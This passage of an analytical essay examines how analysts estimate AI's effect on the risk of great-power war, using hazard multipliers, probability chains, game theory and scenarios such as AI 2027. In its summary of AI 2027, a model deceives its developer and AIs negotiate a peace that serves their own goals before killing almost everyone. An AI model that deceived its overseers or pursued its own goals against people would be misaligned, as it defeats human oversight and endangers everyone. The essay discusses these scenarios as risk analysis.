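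Forecasters can correct for a common cause if they know what it is. In the first example, they could forecast war separately for hostile and calm relations. The chance would be 24% in hostile futures and 6% in calm ones, with or without rapid AI progress, so the apparent effect of AI would disappear. Alexander suggests doing this with many background conditions at once. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for AI forecasters.

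The method can go wrong if AI progress itself changes one of those conditions. If rapid progress makes Washington and Beijing more hostile, and that hostility leads to war, comparing only futures with equally hostile relations would hide the effect the forecaster wants to measure. Models that estimate each causal step separately avoid this problem, but someone still has to supply a number for every step.

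Nobody can check such an estimate against history, because only one course of AI progress will happen. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game about rival civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to measure the effect of that change. The test could show whether AI forecasters can tell a causal effect from a correlation, though real governments may be much harder to predict than players in a game.

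## How do analysts estimate what AI adds to the risk of war?

Most analysts who study AI and war describe how AI could lead to war without estimating how likely that is. The few who use numbers either multiply an ordinary forecast of war by a guessed factor, or split the path to war into steps, guess a probability for each and multiply the guesses. These calculations help show which assumptions matter most, but none has produced an estimate, based on data, of how much AI adds to the risk.

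### Six routes from AI to war

In a 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Zachary Burdette and three colleagues at RAND examine six ways in which AI could help start a war:

- A country with a large lead in AI might see new opportunities for aggression.
- A country that expects its rival to gain such a lead might attack first, which is known as preventive war.
- AI might reduce the human and material costs of fighting, so that leaders are readier to start.
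- Economic and social upheaval might tempt leaders to direct public anger at a foreign enemy.
- AI systems might take military action that nobody intended, through an accident or a loss of control.
- AI tools that advise leaders might give them wrong or very hawkish advice.

The article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* gives general reasons for optimism: leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis-management arrangements limit the damage from mistakes.

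Deterrence matters most for the first three routes, because a country with better AI would still risk its own cities. Crisis management matters most for the fourth. A leader who wants to distract voters from unemployment with a quarrel can pick a weaker enemy, or stop well short of war with a nuclear power. Oversight is the main protection against accidents and bad advice.

These are good reasons to think that war will remain unlikely, but they are weaker evidence of how much AI adds to the risk. All three restraints were in place before AI, and some risk of war remained. If AI doubled the annual chance of a US–China war from 1.8% to 3.6%, Burdette and his colleagues could still be right that AI probably won't cause the next big war.

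### Shifts in power

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are more worried. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they argue that a race to AGI would speed up the automation of warfare, make the balance of power harder to judge and raise fears that the balance was about to change.

Governments can't count a rival's AI the way they count its planes and missiles, and tests of what AI systems can do are often inaccurate. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and both expect to win a war. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computer systems.

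Fear of a sudden shift in power depends on how fast AI could improve. If AI systems took over AI research, one country might quickly pull far ahead, and some analysts worry that it could then neutralise its rival's nuclear deterrent. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that the rival could defeat such efforts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quicker to fire in a crisis.

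Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would start a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a rival's programme. Bombing the rival's data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

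Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion from three scenarios. They find that preventive war is unlikely, but more likely to be started by a country trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than by one trying to prevent a monopoly. This may be because a country with AGI would know that the technology works and might expect to win, while a country without it would have to attack a strong rival based on a prediction. If they are right, most of the risk of preventive war comes after the first country has AGI, and a forecast that ends when AGI arrives would miss it.

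The two sides therefore disagree less about preventive war than their conclusions suggest. Neither thinks it likely, and neither gives a probability.

### Cheap wars, accidents and bad advice

There is little evidence on whether AI makes leaders readier to use force by putting fewer of their own troops at risk. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) reports that existing research suggests uncrewed weapons might have some influence on such decisions, but that the effect "remains unclear". Uncrewed weapons could also make leaders less ready to use force, because losing a machine puts less pressure on them to retaliate. In 2019 Donald Trump called off a strike on Iran after it shot down an American drone, saying that the deaths from the strike would have been out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

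Bad advice is the only one of the six routes with a well-documented recent near miss involving the United States and China. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated in the American military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Officials called off the operation after finding that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report had "almost started a war".

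That is probably an exaggeration, since China might have responded to a boarding with protests or sanctions. The case also supports both sides of the argument, because an AI error got as far as a military operation against a great power, but human checks then caught it.

The AI's contribution is harder to estimate, because human analysts also make intelligence errors without it. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection found none. To measure AI's effect on this route to war, researchers would need to know how often analysts make such errors with and without AI, and what share officials catch in time. AI might raise the number of errors just by letting analysts write more reports.

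The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that current AI is already dangerous in a crisis. They say it can amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information.

Rendall and colleagues add that enemies can manipulate AI systems, and that officials may rely too much on systems whose limits they don't understand. They are also not confident that every nuclear power will keep humans in charge of launch decisions, even though several have promised to. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch, and a weaker state that feared losing its weapons in a first strike might find automation attractive.

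### How AI could make war less likely

All six of RAND's routes raise the risk of war, so adding up their effects would suggest that AI makes war more likely even if it doesn't. An estimate also has to include ways AI could make war less likely.

Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* starts from Fearon's well-known 1995 paper on why rational states fight when a deal would leave both better off. One reason is that each side knows more than the other about its own strength and resolve, and gains by bluffing. Another is that neither can trust the other to keep a deal, especially if one of them is about to become much stronger.

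AI could help with both problems. According to Rendall and colleagues, it could provide better information and help monitor arms control agreements. It might also be less prone than people to the emotions and errors of judgement that make leaders misread each other. Faster economic growth could give states less reason to fight over scarce resources.

Delaney considers credible commitments the most promising way to reduce the risk of a war caused by AI, though also very difficult. If AI made lie detection reliable, leaders could show that they meant to keep their treaties. A superintelligence that refused to help its own country overpower others would also reassure rivals if they could verify this.

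Leaders would still have to accept such arrangements. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* lists national pride among the obstacles, because decision-makers may refuse to give up any sovereignty even when the necessary coordination requires it. Some of the technology is also dangerous, because sensors good enough to check that a country has no more missile launchers than it declared could also guide an attack on them.

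Governments' beliefs about AI may affect the risk of war as much as its actual capabilities do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* presents a framework in which beliefs about technological progress affect how much risk countries will take when they bring AI into their nuclear forces. A government that wrongly believed its rival was far ahead might hurry an unreliable system into service. The risk of war could then rise with no change in the technology, and a forecast that tracked only AI capabilities would miss it.

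### Differences between conditional forecasts

Analysts can turn these arguments into a number by comparing conditional forecasts, multiplying the ordinary risk of war by some factor, or multiplying a chain of probabilities. Some use verbal scales instead. The simplest method is to compare conditional forecasts, which means estimating the chance of war if AI progress is fast and if it is slow, then subtracting the second from the first. The main weakness of this method, as the conditional forecasts from LEAP and Metaculus have shown, is that fast progress may coincide with other causes of war.

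Even if AI caused the whole difference between the forecasts for fast and slow progress, that difference would overstate how much the possibility of fast progress adds to the overall chance of war. Suppose the chance of war is 20% with fast progress and 12% with slow progress, and the two are equally likely. The overall chance is then 16%, so the possibility of fast progress adds four percentage points, half the eight-point difference between the forecasts. Neither figure includes what slow progress might add compared with no progress.

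### Hazard multipliers

A hazard multiplier starts from the ordinary annual chance of war and raises or lowers it for a limited period. Let h be the ordinary annual hazard, t the number of years in the forecast, k the number of unusual years and m the multiplier for those years. The chance of war is

P = 1 − e^(−h(t + (m − 1)k))

To illustrate, take the 1.8% a year that Metaculus's forecast for a US–China war implies, and suppose that AI triples it for three years out of ten:

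- without the increase: 1 − e^(−0.018 × 10) = 16.5%
- with the increase: 1 − e^(−0.018 × 16) = 25.0%

If AI triples the annual risk of war for three years of a decade, those three years carry as much risk as nine ordinary ones, and the decade carries as much as sixteen. AI then adds 8.5 percentage points to the decade's risk. The tripling is an assumption chosen for the example and doesn't come from any study.

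The table shows the chance of war over ten years for other multipliers, starting from the same 1.8%.

| Hazard in the unusual years | One unusual year | Three unusual years | Five unusual years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the ordinary rate | 15.7% | 14.2% | 12.6% |
| Doubled | 18.0% | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Tripled | 19.4% | 25.0% | 30.2% |
| Ten times the ordinary rate | 29.0% | 48.6% | 62.8% |

The length of the dangerous period matters about as much as its intensity. One year at ten times the ordinary annual risk of war adds nearly as much risk as five years at three times the ordinary level. So two analysts could both estimate a 30% chance of war during the transition to AGI, even though one imagines a short panic and the other a long period of tension.

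The method's main advantage is that it makes these assumptions visible. But it can count AI's effect twice, because the ordinary rate may already include it. Metaculus users could consider AI when they gave a 15% chance of war before 2035. Suppose they already expected the annual rate to triple for three of the remaining 9.13 years. The ordinary rate would then be 0.1625/15.13, or about 1.1% a year, and the chance of war without AI's effect would be 9%. AI would account for about six of the 15 points, and tripling the 1.8% annual rate would add its effect again. The users probably included much less than this, since AI was not on their list of the main influences on an invasion of Taiwan, but nobody has asked them for a forecast without AI.

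### From small wars to a great-power war

A chain of multiplied probabilities can be more informative than a single multiplier, because the analyst has to say how a war would start. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) uses two such chains to examine whether smaller conflicts, such as civil wars and proxy wars, could lead to a great-power war as AI advances.

Their Model A follows a single conflict as it grows:

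P = R_NGPC × R_inv × R_esc × (1 − R_de)

R_NGPC is the rate of conflicts that are not between great powers. R_inv is the chance that great powers join such a conflict on opposing sides, and R_esc is the chance that their involvement creates pressure to escalate. R_de is the chance that they de-escalate.

Kempkey and colleagues don't fill in the numbers, but made-up ones show how the model behaves. The Uppsala programme recorded 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its data begin in 1946. Suppose there are 60 a year, great powers take opposing sides in 10% of them, 5% of those produce serious pressure to escalate, and de-escalation succeeds 95% of the time:

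60 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.015

That is about 1.5% a year. If de-escalation succeeded only 90% of the time, the estimate would double to 3%. Doubling the number of conflicts, or the amount of great-power involvement, would have the same effect. A small decline in leaders' ability to stop a crisis could therefore matter more than a large increase in the number of crises. That ability is also very hard to measure, because serious crises between great powers are rare.

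Kempkey and colleagues call the result the probability of a great-power war given a smaller conflict. But a probability that assumes the smaller conflict has already happened shouldn't include the rate of such conflicts. Because the formula includes that rate, the result is the expected number of great-power wars that start this way each year. When that number is small, it is almost the same as the annual probability of such a war.

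Their Model B covers indirect effects, in which many small conflicts together make relations between great powers worse:

P = E_inst × R_crisis × R_c→g

R_crisis is the ordinary rate of crises between great powers, and R_c→g is the chance that a crisis becomes a war. Their product is the ordinary hazard of great-power war. E_inst, the instability effect, multiplies that hazard to account for smaller conflicts. A value of 1 means that they make no difference, and a value above 1 means that they make great-power war more likely.

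The political part of the instability effect includes mistrust over proxy wars, countries changing patrons and weaker international norms. The military part comes from countries testing AI weapons in small wars, which could speed up an arms race. Kempkey and colleagues give the example of the war in Ukraine, during which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have shared battlefield lessons and drone technology.

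Neither model has a term for AI, so AI affects the estimate by changing the terms the model does have. For instance, autonomous weapons might hit a great power's forces by mistake, or disinformation might make it harder for leaders to communicate. To calculate how much risk AI adds, an analyst would have to estimate the terms twice, once with a given course of AI progress and once without it, multiply the terms in each case, and subtract the second product from the first.

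### What the Cold War record can show

The Cold War is the obvious test for Model A, because it had dozens of proxy conflicts but no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the risk of such a war was still high and that leaders managed it, sometimes barely. American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms from 1977 to 1984, or almost three a week. In 41% of 58 cases, a great power's commitment to defend an ally failed to stop the adversary from escalating.

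This is possible, but the record is also consistent with a low risk. Staff assessed and dismissed the false alarms, which might show either that the world came close to disaster or that the procedures worked well. Many of the 58 adversaries were not superpowers, and escalating against a small ally is very different from fighting the ally's protector.

A record of no proxy conflicts becoming superpower wars is also consistent with a wide range of escalation rates. If there were 40 proxy conflicts, and each had a 7% chance of becoming a superpower war, the chance that none would is 0.93^40, or about 5%. That is unlikely but possible, and a rate of 1% or 2% would fit the record easily.

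The finding that zero small wars became great-power wars also depends on which states are considered great powers. Kempkey and colleagues describe the Korean War as the closest call, one that ended in an armistice rather than a great-power war. But if China was already a great power in 1950, the Korean War did become a great-power war.

AI's effect on the risk of war depends on whether the restraints of the Cold War last. Leaders then had hours to decide, direct lines of communication and enough distance from their proxies to stay out of some fights. Kempkey and colleagues think AI could weaken all three. They also accept that better early warning could offset some of the damage, and that deniable proxies may help great powers avoid a direct clash. Russia relied on proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and the conflict escalated sharply when it abandoned them for an open invasion in 2022.

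### Verbal scales

Kempkey and colleagues express probabilities in words rather than numbers. They use the probability yardstick of the British intelligence services, which ties each term to a fixed range so that every expert means the same thing by it. "Unlikely" means 25–35%, "realistic possibility" means 40% to just under 50%, "likely or probable" means 55–75%, and "highly likely" means 80–90%.

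When Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI is "likely" to raise the chance of escalation, "likely" describes how confident they are that the chance will rise, not how much it will rise. They would use the same word for a 60% chance that the escalation rate goes up by a hundredth and a 60% chance that it goes up tenfold. They acknowledge this and warn readers not to assume that the effects are large.

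They conclude overall that proxy conflicts are "somewhat likely" to raise the risk of great-power war as AI advances, though perhaps only slightly. "Somewhat likely" isn't on the British scale, so the most important judgement on this route has no probability range. We also can't multiply these judgements together, because knowing that one term has a 60% chance of rising and another has a 70% chance doesn't tell us how much their product will change.

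Kempkey and colleagues also decline to estimate the risk of great-power war itself. They ask whether smaller conflicts might be within a factor of ten of great-power conflict as a source of catastrophic risk, and say they want to find out whether the idea is plausible enough to deserve more research. That limit is sensible given how little data there is, but it means they can't confirm the factor of ten, which would require estimating both risks. Their two models also leave out wars that start directly between great powers, whether over Taiwan or over AGI.

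### A chain from war to AI risk

McGuire and Ottinger put a number on every step of their chain, but it starts with a war and includes AI as one of the catastrophes that could follow, not as a cause of the war. McGuire, who did the analysis, estimated how much a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would add to the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100.

The first part is his 0.9% chance of nuclear war, the product of a 37% chance of an invasion, a 50% chance that the United States intervenes and a 5% chance that the war turns nuclear.

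The second part covers lost cooperation. After an invasion, the United States and China might stop working together on AI safety and pandemics even if they never fought each other. McGuire introduces this part with the words "let's make up some numbers":

- The chance of an AI or biological catastrophe is 10%, made up of 7% for AI and 3% for biology.
- People could prevent 40% of that risk, and 75% of the preventable part depends on international coordination.
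- Of the part that depends on coordination, 65% requires the United States and China to cooperate.
- An invasion would reduce the prospects for cooperation by 33%.

Multiplying all these gives 0.64 percentage points. McGuire adds the two parts and gets about 1.5 points, which would be 8% of the total catastrophic risk that experts estimate for this century, or 17% of the risk that superforecasters estimate.

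The sum seems to mix two quantities. The 0.9% already accounts for the 37% chance that China invades, but the 0.64 points seem to be the increase if it does. Weighting both parts by the chance of an invasion gives 0.9 + 0.2, or about 1.2 points if the parts aren't rounded before adding. This is how much the possibility of an invasion adds to today's risk. Assuming an invasion in both parts gives 2.5 + 0.6, or about 3.1 points, which is how much higher the risk would be if one happened.

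To support the 5%, McGuire cites, among other estimates, the forecaster Peter Wildeford's 5% chance that a given incident leads to a nuclear exchange with at least one death, but McGuire's catastrophe requires more than 800 million deaths. He treats the two events as nearly the same because he expects that a nuclear war between the United States and China would use a large share of their weapons. If only half of such wars killed more than 800 million people, the 0.9% would fall to about 0.5%.

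### Where multiplied chains go wrong

McGuire's chain also shows how much the result depends on whose estimates go into it. For the first two steps, he used the Metaculus users' estimate of 37% instead of his own 25%, and his own estimate of 50% instead of their 62%. The chance of nuclear war is 0.6% with his own numbers throughout and 1.1% with the users' numbers for both of those steps.

The third step is even less certain. McGuire lists estimates from about 1%, for a conflict between India and Pakistan, to 6.7%, for crises like the one over Cuba. Taking the lowest and highest values for every step, including the users' later forecast of 41% for an invasion, gives

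- lowest: 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.1%
- highest: 0.41 × 0.62 × 0.067 = 1.7%

The highest estimate is about 14 times the lowest, though each input looks reasonable on its own. The inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the plausible range is somewhat narrower. Even so, "probably between 0.2% and 1.5%" would still reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure of 0.9%.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is only correct if each probability assumes that the previous steps have happened. People often use general averages instead. Suppose small wars come in two equally common kinds. In one, great powers take opposing sides 40% of the time but act through deniable proxies, so only 5% of those cases escalate. In the other, they take sides 10% of the time, and 25% of those cases escalate. Multiplying the average rate of taking sides (25%) by the average of the two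 escalation rates (15%) gives 3.75%, but only 2.25% of the wars escalate. Kempkey and colleagues suspect a relationship of this kind, because great powers that are deeply involved in a proxy war may take more care to keep their involvement deniable.

Analysts could make the opposite error if AI affects several steps at once. In the made-up version of Model A, suppose AI increases three things by half: great-power involvement, the pressure to escalate and the chance that de-escalation fails. Together, these changes multiply the risk by 1.5³, raising it from 1.5% to about 5% a year. If AI increases each by only a tenth, the risk rises to 2%. An analyst who changes one step at a time would badly underestimate the risk in the first case.

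Adding up the risks from separate routes has a different problem, because it can count the same war more than once. If an AI adviser exaggerated a rival's progress and a frightened government attacked, the war would be both a preventive war and a result of bad advice, so adding separate estimates for RAND's routes would count it twice. Kempkey and colleagues have the same problem, because the spread of AI to more countries and armed groups drives several of their routes. Other routes may reinforce each other, so the researchers can't tell whether their separate assessments overstate or understate the total.

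Analysts disagree even on how to group AI's effects on the risk of war. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior security officials, groups them by what states do: deterrence and the use of force, the resources behind national power, and the ability to understand a changing world. A better AI system for analysing satellite images could belong to all three.

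Analysts' estimates leave out some of the ways AI could lead to war. RAND's six routes don't include AI making a disputed territory more valuable, but Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, partly because so many advanced chips come from there. It is uncertain whether this effect raises or lowers the risk, since Continuum Economics thought the same chips would make Trump less willing to abandon the island. Estimates built as a chain of steps also leave out feedback. If an invasion ended cooperation on AI, as McGuire expects, the race that followed might make another war more likely, but his calculation doesn't include that added risk.

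### Multipliers without data

A hazard multiplier avoids the problem of missing steps because it covers every route to war. But analysts have to look outside the calculation to choose its size. One possible guide is the period from 1914 to 1939, when large wars were almost five times as frequent as they were afterwards. A fivefold increase for three years would raise the ten-year chance in the earlier example from 16.5% to 33%. That is probably too high as a best guess, because we know only in hindsight that the period was violent, and nobody has shown that a new technology caused the violence.

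Analysts lack data on how AI affects the risk of war, and their uncertainty raises the estimate. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* estimates that a tenfold fall in the risk of nuclear war is about as likely as a tenfold rise. Metaculus's forecast of nuclear conflict implies an annual risk of 0.17%, or 1.7% over ten years. The ten-year risk would be about 16% if the annual risk rose tenfold and about 0.2% if it fell tenfold. The average of the two is 8%, almost five times the original 1.7%, because a small risk can rise by many more percentage points than it can fall.

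So an analyst who has no idea whether AI will raise or lower the risk of war should still expect it to raise the risk on average, provided that very large multipliers are possible. The estimate depends almost entirely on how large they are. If AI could only double or halve the risk, rather than multiply or divide it by ten, the average would be only about 2.1%.

Better evidence would require separately testing each way AI could raise the risk of war. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, researchers have studied the claim that AI destabilises crises mainly through literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames designed to give perspective rather than evaluate strategy. Experiments could randomly give some teams of officials an AI adviser in a simulated crisis and compare how often teams with and without one escalate. This would measure AI's effect on their decisions, but not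 how often real crises will happen.

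## What do AGI scenarios and strategy papers imply about war?

The most widely read texts about a race to AGI describe how the United States and China could come close to war, but they don't estimate how likely a war is. They are more useful for showing which assumptions make war likely. The most important assumptions are about whether a lead in AI keeps growing, whether the trailing country can see that it is losing, and whether the two governments can make a deal that both trust.

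### Races that end in a deal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

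He therefore expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first, because the trailing country would have only a short time to disable the leader's data centres. He also noted that people expected both AGI and China's readiness to invade Taiwan by around 2027, and he saw "a real chance" that the race would end during a world war. He gives no number, and "a real chance" could mean 10% or 40%. It also isn't an estimate of how much AI adds to the risk of war, since a war over Taiwan might start for reasons unrelated to AI.

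Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a lead of about two years and, once it is clearly winning, offer China a deal. China would accept rules on safety and nonproliferation in return for a share of the benefits and a US promise not to interfere in its affairs. He thinks an earlier treaty would be unstable, because a few months of cheating could give either side a decisive advantage. But the United States would be making the offer just when China's leaders could see that they were about to lose, which is when they would have the strongest reason to attack.

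In the more detailed scenario of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional American company automates AI research in 2027. China has stolen one of the company's models but has only a tenth of the world's AI computing power. By August the White House has asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres, and hawks in Beijing want to move against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of American AI chips. The company then finds signs that its best model is deceiving it, and the story splits into two versions.

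In the "race" ending, the company keeps using the model, and the United States rejects China's offer of large concessions in exchange for a pause. Both countries build new weapons until 2029, when their AIs negotiate a peace that serves the AIs' own goals. The deal puts an AI in charge, and it kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to safer models and loses its lead. China considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown, but the American president tries to win anyway, hoping China won't fight. The two countries' AIs reach a deal in July 2028, and two years later the AIs help overthrow the Chinese government.

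Neither ending of AI 2027 includes a great-power war, but this doesn't mean that Kokotajlo and colleagues think war is unlikely. According to the summary on its website, a race to superintelligence will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". Both endings avoid war because the AIs find a way to make a treaty binding. Each country replaces its chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, which enforces the treaty. If the AIs couldn't make the treaty binding, or if leaders didn't trust the result, the same events could easily lead to war.

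### Attacks on the leader's AI programme

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage any rival that tried to gain dominance through AI. They could begin with cyberattacks on the computers that train its models and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat is supposed to keep the peace because no government should try for dominance if it expects to be sabotaged. The paper contains no estimate of how often the threat would fail to deter a government, or how often sabotage would lead to war.

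AI 2027 includes a mild version of this. In the slowdown ending, American cyberattacks slow Chinese AI progress by about 25%, and later by 40%, without any fighting. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, also predicts that hacking will be among the first AI skills to matter in geopolitics.

Much of this sabotage would not count as a great-power war. A cyberattack might kill nobody, and a missile strike on a remote data centre might kill a few hundred people, below the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. Whether a war followed would depend on how the victim retaliated. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could therefore be right to expect sabotage even if war remained rare.

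Their theory also requires China to believe that it would lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, examines this premise and takes such a loss to mean that the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. The danger to China depends on the gap between the two countries' AI, so China would probably be safe if its systems stayed nearly as good as America's. This makes a red line hard to set, because Chinese leaders would have to judge when the gap had become intolerable, and they could attack over a gap that would soon have closed.

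*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) goes further and derives an attack from a few assumptions:

1. The superpowers fail to agree on a way to stop the development of dangerous AI.
2. AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research. The country with the best AI then also improves its AI fastest, so its lead keeps growing.
3. A large enough lead in AI brings overwhelming military power.

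These premises imply that the superpowers will race to superintelligence with heavy state support. The race has three possible outcomes: one country permanently dominates the world, humans lose control of the AI, or a trailing country attacks the leading country's AI programme and starts a great-power war.

A fourth assumption that makes war likely is that the trailing country can see defeat coming. If AI progress is predictable, or if the leader fails to hide its programme, the trailing country will at some point realise that it must attack now or lose for good. If it gets no warning, the leader may win, or lose control of its AI, before anyone attacks.

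The model's summary, also titled *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, argues that fast AI progress should be easier to forecast than most things, because access to the best AI would largely determine everything else. That is true only if the second and third assumptions hold. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to wipe out any lead, as China's theft nearly does for a time in AI 2027. Fearon's doubts about whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence apply to the third assumption. Rendall and colleagues also think China doesn't yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. That wouldn't rule out an attack, because a country can fear its rival's AI without trying to match it.

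Analysts also disagree about the fourth assumption, or at least about whether it is good for countries to know where they stand. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps's essay "Racing Toward Clarity" argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. But *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that a country that believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is losing might consider extreme responses, including nuclear ones.

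Both could be right, because a government may go to war either when it wrongly expects to win or when it sees that it will soon be far behind. Aschenbrenner's two-year lead would give the United States more time to make its AI safe, but China would also see that it was falling behind, unless the United States could hide its lead.

The model also covers smaller nuclear powers, which could threaten to use their weapons if a superpower came close to superintelligence. In the model, such threats are very unreliable because the red lines would be vague and the smaller power could only carry out its threat in full or do nothing. Whether a resulting war counted as a great-power war would depend on the definition of a great power.

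### Agreement instead of a race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory and finds that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest if losing control of superintelligence would be harmful enough. It therefore questions the assumption that the superpowers won't agree to stop.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose two equally strong countries value winning the race at +100 and losing it at −100. Any race has a 20% chance of ending in a loss of control, which costs each of them L. Each country's expected payoff is then:

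- both race: 0.4 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 − 0.2L = −0.2L
- both stop: 0
- it races alone: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2L = 80 − 0.2L

Both countries do better if both stop than if both race. But if L is below 400, each can gain by racing while the other has stopped, so the agreement is likely to collapse. If L is above 400, neither gains by cheating, but a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too, because stopping would let the rival win. The countries therefore still need a way to check on each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also presents evidence that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely.

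In July 2026 Kokotajlo and his team published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China make such an agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries develop AI gradually. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after more than a decade of safety research.

The scenario is a proposal, not a prediction. Its authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo. They think countries could verify the deal because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. If the deal broke down, the data centres built under it would be destroyed so that nobody could restart the race with far more computing power. This rule could cause a crisis, because if a government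 refused to give up its new data centres, its rival would have to accept the threat or attack them.

80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists World War III among the five main problems Kokotajlo expects from a race, but gives no probability for it. He has estimated other risks. He thinks it more likely than not that AIs would turn on people under current conditions, and he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with the deal.

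We can fairly infer only that Kokotajlo takes the risk of war seriously, because the 5–20% chance of a deal is not enough to calculate the chance of war. That range covers only agreements like the one in *AI 2040*, and both endings of *AI 2027* have a different kind. Even if it covered every kind of deal, and a race could end only in war, a deal or surrender, war and surrender would share the other 80–95%. The chance of war would then be 8–10% if war made up a tenth of that remainder and 40–48% if it made up half.

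### Scenario sets from research bodies

Think tanks often publish several scenarios at once so that governments can test their plans against different futures. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They consulted experts and used morphological analysis, in which researchers list the main uncertainties, write several possible answers to each and look for consistent combinations. One possibility they explored was that AI capabilities would stop improving.

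This method is meant to cover a wide range of futures, so we can't infer the probability of war from the number of scenarios that include one. Five scenarios aren't each 20% likely, and together they may leave out most of what could happen.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists global war caused by competition between AI superpowers as one of several risks, which also include a worldwide tyranny and the decline of countries that adopt AI too slowly. The paper evidently treats war as plausible, but war could have been listed whether its chance was estimated at 1% or 30%.

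### Why a scenario is not a forecast

Kokotajlo and colleagues call AI 2027 a forecast. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next. The pace of progress it describes for 2027 was roughly their median guess, though they thought progress could be up to five times faster or slower. But a scenario can be unlikely as a whole even if each step in it is likely.

The argument in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* shows how quickly the probability falls. For it to end in an attack, the superpowers must fail to reach a deal, AI must automate AI research, the lead must bring overwhelming military power, the trailing country must notice in time, and it must then decide to attack. If each of these five steps has a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is

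0.7⁵ = 0.168, or about 17%

If a sixth step, in which the attack grows into a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths, also had a 70% chance, the combined chance would fall to 12%. The result depends heavily on what "likely" means. On the British intelligence services' scale, the word covers 55–75%, so five likely steps could have a combined chance of 5% to 24%.

Extra detail can still make a story more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. A break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason, but the second group gave higher probabilities. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, which made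 it easier to imagine.

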